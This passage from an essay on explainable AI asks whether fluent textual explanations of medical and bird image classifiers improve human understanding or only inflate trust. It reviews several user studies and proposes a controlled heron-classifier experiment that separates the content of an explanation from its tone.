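A faithful explanation can also fail to help. Suppose a white patch on an X-ray caused the classifier to output "pneumonia", but the patch is a collapsed part of the lung. An explanation that names the patch is faithful, but a doctor who sees the patch on the X-ray may accept the wrong diagnosis. Another faithful explanation might attribute the prediction to a fine texture near the edge of the image, and most doctors couldn't tell whether that was a good reason.

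### Separating fluency from content

A well-written text may raise trust regardless of what it says. Xu and colleagues suggest that text offers a complete story, while readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar pictures. That completeness can create an illusion of understanding. A phrase such as "irregular border" can also make people see an ambiguous border as irregular. In one of their examples, the classifier mistook a harmless but abnormal-looking mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. The researchers add that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

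Kayser and colleagues similarly suspect that the assertive or human-like character of language is responsible. Their generator learned its tone from radiologists who had examined the images they described, so it can sound as confident as a radiologist even when it describes a finding that isn't there.

Some results fit this account. In the X-ray experiment, an explanation's correctness affected accuracy less when it was a text than when it was a heatmap. In the mole experiment, when the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, text improved accuracy by about 12 points more than a heatmap did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay participants also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

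People pay some attention to what an explanation says. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but they relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can misstate a classifier's reasons without contradicting itself, and readers would not catch that error by noticing contradictions.

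Comparing textual explanations with heatmaps cannot isolate the effect of fluency, because the two also carry different information. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a better design for this, showing participants a picture with a scenario, a model's moral judgment and its reasoning, and varying the tone and correctness of the reasoning separately. The errors include omissions, inconsistencies and inventions. Reasoning without these errors can still misstate what produced the output, so testing causal explanations requires a different manipulation.

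A study could use two heron classifiers, one that relies on water and one that relies on the neck. For each classifier, some participants would read "This is a heron because it is standing in shallow water" and others would read "This is a heron because it has a long grey neck". The sentences are similar in length and tone, and each is true of one classifier and false of the other. The neck may sound like a better reason, but that advantage cancels out across the two classifiers.

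Participants would then predict each classifier's label for a heron on a lawn and a bird with a shortened neck in the lake. If they predict better after reading the true cause, they have learned from its content. Adding a clumsy version of each sentence would show how much fluency contributes to trust. To test whether people can notice a false explanation, the experimenters would also have to show them the classifier's labels for several other pictures, because participants would otherwise have no way to tell which of the two sentences was false.
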